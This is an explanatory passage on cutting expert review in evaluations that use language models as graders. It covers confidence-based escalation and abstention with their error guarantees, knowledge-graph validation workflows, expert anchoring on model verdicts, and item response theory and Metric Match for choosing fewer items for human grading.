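Jung and colleagues used three graders. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, judged each case first. If its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. They measured confidence by prompting each grader several times, each time with a few examples of a different person's choices, and averaging the resulting probabilities, so confidence was low when these simulated people disagreed.

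With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the system kept 55.7% of the verdicts and met the target in 90.8% of the trials. With a target of 85% on chat answers, it kept 63.2% and met the target in 91.0% of the trials. Both success rates match the design, which allowed a 10% chance of missing the target. Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate, without the allowance for luck, kept about as many verdicts on summaries (57.7%) but met the target in less than half of the trials.

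People also agreed less often on the chat cases that the graders declined to judge (82%) than on the rest (90%). The answers that reach the expert are therefore probably harder than average, and the expert's verdicts on them are probably less reliable.

These results concern preferences, but Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, applied the idea to factual questions and added a search step. The grader first judges an answer from memory. If its confidence is too low, the system searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the grader judge again. If its confidence is then below a second threshold, the grader abstains and the answer goes to a person. The researchers tested four small graders, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from each of four general-knowledge sets. The table gives the percentage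 of verdicts that the largest grader, Qwen3-14B, could keep at three error targets.

| Question set | Qwen3-8B's answers: 5% | 10% | 20% | Llama-3.1-70B's answers: 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21 | 78 | 100 | 12 | 46 | 100 |
| PopQA | 19 | 89 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 77 |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 26 | 86 | 0 | 7 | 53 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 5 | 81 | 0 | 5 | 51 |

The average error rate stayed at or below the target in every test, but with a 5% target, no grader kept more than 21% of its verdicts on any set. With these graders, an expert would have to read at least 790 of the 1,000 answers in the example above, and often all of them. Leading models would probably keep more, but the study didn't test any as graders.

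The search step appears to help a great deal. At the 20% target, it raised the share of verdicts that Qwen3-8B could keep on Natural Questions from 7% to 82%. Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence, but one of their controls suggests that the new prompt also mattered. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B kept 5% of its verdicts from memory alone, 57% with the new prompt but no search results, and 74% with both. Asking the grader whether its first verdict was right raised the share only to 7%.

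The method also tries many pairs of thresholds and picks the one that keeps the most verdicts, so the chosen pair may have performed well by chance. Correcting for this restores the formal guarantee but, with Qwen3-8B, cuts the share of verdicts kept from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. An evaluator could avoid most of the loss by choosing perhaps ten pairs in advance and correcting only for those.

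### Confident errors and unfamiliar topics

Graders can be wrong with high confidence. In one of Badshah and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-14B called it "a well-documented fact" that Steve Carell had voiced a *SpongeBob* character whom Johnny Depp actually voiced. The guarantee still holds if such errors are as common in the calibration examples as in the new answers, but they raise the threshold, so fewer verdicts pass. If 6% of even the most confident verdicts are wrong, no threshold can meet a 5% error target, and every answer goes to the expert.

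The guarantee fails when the calibration labels contain the same errors as the grader's verdicts. In the factual study, another model labeled the answers by comparing them with a reference, so a mistake in the reference could make a wrong verdict look right. Expert labels can have the same problem if the experts and the grader rely on the same outdated papers.

The error rate on rare facts can also be much higher than the 5% average. If 630 of the 700 accepted verdicts concern well-known compounds and 2% of those are wrong, about 22 of the 70 verdicts on rare compounds, nearly a third, could be wrong without the total exceeding the limit of 35. Setting a separate threshold for rare compounds would prevent this, but the evaluator would need at least 59 accepted calibration examples about them, and more if any are wrong. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent methods that control the error rate within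 groups in this way.

A grader that passes nearly every answer can have a low error rate as well as high percentage agreement. A curator who wants a clean database should therefore calibrate on the answers the grader passes, and require that few of those are false.

The calculation also assumes that the calibration examples resemble the answers to be graded. Lee and colleagues, who studied how to correct model graders' averages, note that researchers often build calibration sets to find out how a grader fails, while test sets reflect realistic use. The share of right answers can therefore differ between the two sets. *SHIFT-JEV* reports that earlier work found that such guarantees fail on different data unless someone verifies them again.

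Calibration may still hold after small changes. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on chat answers from one group of models and tested on answers from another, they still met the target more than 90% of the time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months. Many of the retrieved pages had changed, but the average error rate stayed below the target. Neither test involved a new subject, and Badshah and colleagues say that a new task, grader or tested model requires recalibration.

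Suppose an evaluator calibrates a grader on fungal alkaloids, where 3% of its confident verdicts are wrong, and then uses it on compounds from marine sponges, where 15% are wrong. If half of the 700 accepted verdicts concern sponges, about 63 will be wrong instead of 35 or fewer. An expert who checked 60 randomly chosen accepted verdicts on sponges would find about nine errors, enough to show that the threshold no longer works.

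### Nine ways to check a knowledge graph

Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, compared escalation with other ways of dividing the work. They used a knowledge graph of computer science that software had extracted from 6.7 million papers. The existing software treats statements that several papers support as reliable, uses a trained classifier to assess the rest, and removes statements that break rules about which kinds of entity can be related.

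The main experiment used 3,600 statements that three senior researchers had already judged, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. Here, precision is the percentage of kept statements that are correct, recall is the percentage of correct statements that are kept, and F1 combines the two as before. The table shows the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column comes from a second experiment with new experts and 600 of the statements.

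| Who checks what | Precision | Recall | F1 | Expert checks | F1, new experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing software only | 75 | 79 | 77 | 0 | 75 |
| 1. Experts check everything | 88 | 87 | 87 | 3,600 | 64 (estimate) |
| 2. Experts check all that the software keeps | 93 | 71 | 81 | 1,800 | 56 |
| 3. Experts check only kept statements with little support | 83 | 77 | 80 | 600 | 72 |
| 4. Same as 3, but the model checks the well-supported ones | 87 | 69 | 77 | 600 | 67 |
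| 5. Experts settle disagreements between model and software | 78 | 86 | 82 | 444 | 79 |
| 6. Experts settle disagreements about removals only | 75 | 87 | 81 | 324 | 78 |
| 7. Model checks all that the software keeps | 81 | 69 | 75 | 0 | 71 |
| 8. Model overrules the software on statements with little support | 74 | 87 | 80 | 0 | 79 |
| 9. Model checks everything alone | 61 | 85 | 71 | 0 | 69 |

Tsaneva and colleagues favour having experts settle disagreements (workflow 5), which gave nearly the best F1 with about an eighth of the expert work of a full review. But their main experiment overstates the experts' accuracy, because it simulated an expert by picking one of the three original verdicts at random and comparing it with the majority of the same three. In the second experiment, four doctoral researchers judged the statements afresh. In workflow 2 they rejected nearly half of the correct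 statements that the software had kept, and recall fell to 42%. They were less senior than the original experts, but some statements, such as "information integration acquires patient address", are also vague enough for experts to disagree about.

Workflows 5 and 8 use the model on the same statements and differ only in who settles the disagreements. F1 was 2 to 4 points higher, depending on the model, when simulated experts settled them. With the new experts, the advantage was at most one point, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 600 statements, so there is little evidence that their 60 to 75 checks improved the result.

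Sending the expert only disagreements also misses errors that the software and the model share. In workflow 5, 22% of kept statements were still wrong. A curator who cares most about precision would do better with workflow 4 and GPT-4o, which reached 90% precision with 600 expert checks in the main experiment and 84% with the new experts. Its recall was lower, at 66% and 57%.

### Showing experts the model's verdict

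Showing experts the grader's verdict along with an escalated answer might save time, but it could lead to *anchoring*, where people stay too close to the first answer they see.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Without suggestions, the majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When workers saw those labels first, the majority chose 81–87% of them. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were the same. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

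Some of the extra agreement may have been an improvement, since suggestions can remind people of labels they would otherwise miss. The task has no independent right answers to check this against. Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts might be less easily influenced than crowd workers.

Studies of medical researchers extracting data from papers found more benefit. In a pilot in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers saw a model's extractions for half of their tasks. Their accuracy was 0.85 with the model and 0.80 without it, and the average time per task fell from 114 to 83 seconds. They said the extractions were imperfect but helped them find the right place in the paper. A randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, estimated a time saving of about 23%, which was not statistically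 significant. Accuracy was 100% with and without the model, so the task was too easy to show whether people relied too much on the model.

In both medical studies, the right answer was in the paper in front of the researcher. Checking whether a fungus makes a compound may take a long literature search, which makes it more tempting to accept a plausible verdict. The reported accuracies also don't show what the researchers did when the model was wrong. This matters because Huang and colleagues' experts never corrected a mistake that the model shared. To measure over-reliance directly, an evaluator could add some deliberately wrong verdicts to those the experts see and count how many the experts approve.

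Anchoring does the most damage in the calibration set. Suppose 40 of a grader's 350 confident verdicts (11%) are wrong. If the expert sees each verdict first and accepts 30 of the wrong ones, only ten errors are recorded, and the calculation certifies an error rate of 5%. The expert should therefore grade calibration examples without seeing the grader's verdicts.

For other answers, the expert can give a verdict first and see the model's afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) uses this order for labelling text in several languages, and its model found some labels that people had overlooked. This order saves no time on the first judgement, but it lets the expert reconsider answers where the two verdicts differ. To save time as well, the evaluator could show the expert the passages that the search found without the model's verdict.

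### Asking fewer questions

An evaluator can also shorten the test itself, which saves expert time whenever someone has to grade every answer from each new model. *Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, helps to choose questions that reveal the most about a model's ability. It uses the results of earlier models to estimate how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A common version gives the probability of a right answer as

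*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates models. The information that a question gives about *θ* is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when the model has an even chance of getting it right. For a model with an ability of 1 and questions with *a* = 1.5, a question of difficulty 1 gives about 23 times as much information as one of difficulty −2, which the model would get right 99% of the time.

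The evaluator can select a fixed set of representative questions by grouping those that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, taking one from each group and weighting it by the size of the group. In *adaptive testing*, the evaluator instead chooses each question based on how the model did on the previous ones, so that the difficulty stays close to the model's estimated ability. This suits tests that a program can grade immediately. If an expert grades the answers, the evaluator has to choose questions in batches or wait for each grade.

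Both methods can leave out rare topics. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 30 of them about fungal alkaloids, and every earlier model failed all 30. Grouping by past results would put them with all the other questions that no model answered correctly, and the short test might include none of them. An adaptive test would rarely select them, because they look too hard for most models. If a new model had learned this literature and answered all 30 correctly, it would gain three percentage points on the full test and possibly nothing on the short one. The formula assumes a single scale of ability, so it cannot represent a model that is average overall but strong on fungal alkaloids.

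Even a proportional selection of 100 questions would keep only three about fungal alkaloids, so the score on that topic could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The overall average could still be accurate, but a separate score for the topic would need about 25 of the original 30 questions to get a margin of error of roughly 18 points. Shortening the test therefore does little to reduce expert review on the topics where experts are scarcest.

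*Metric Match* selects the answers that humans grade to check a model grader. Unell and colleagues first calculate how well the grader agrees with several other models on all the answers, which requires no human grades. They then draw 20 random subsets and choose the one on which this agreement is closest to its value on all the answers. For example, if the grader's average correlation with the other models is 0.62 on all the answers and 0.48, 0.71 and 0.61 on three of the subsets, they would prefer the third.

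Across 75 combinations of grader, dataset and criterion, Metric Match reduced the average error in the estimated agreement with humans by 18.7% compared with a random subset. It needed 32.5% fewer human grades on average to match a random subset's precision. In one medical example, 25 grades were as good as 50 random ones, saving about $1,040. The benefit in any single use is far less certain, because Metric Match beat a random subset in only 53.8% of individual trials, and in 46.5% of trials that used 50 grades and Krippendorff's alpha as the measure.

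Metric Match works only if subsets that misrepresent how much the models agree with each other also misrepresent how much the grader agrees with humans. Unell and colleagues found evidence that it does worse than random selection when this assumption fails. The assumption is likely to fail for rare facts, because several models may accept the same plausible error. Their agreement would then look normal even on a subset that contains none of the answers an expert would reject.

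A small subset may also miss the topic. If 30 of 300 answers concern rare compounds, a random subset of 25 contains 2.5 such answers on average, and about one subset in 16 contains none. As with a random sample, the evaluator can include extra answers about rare compounds in every candidate subset and give each of them less weight to compensate.
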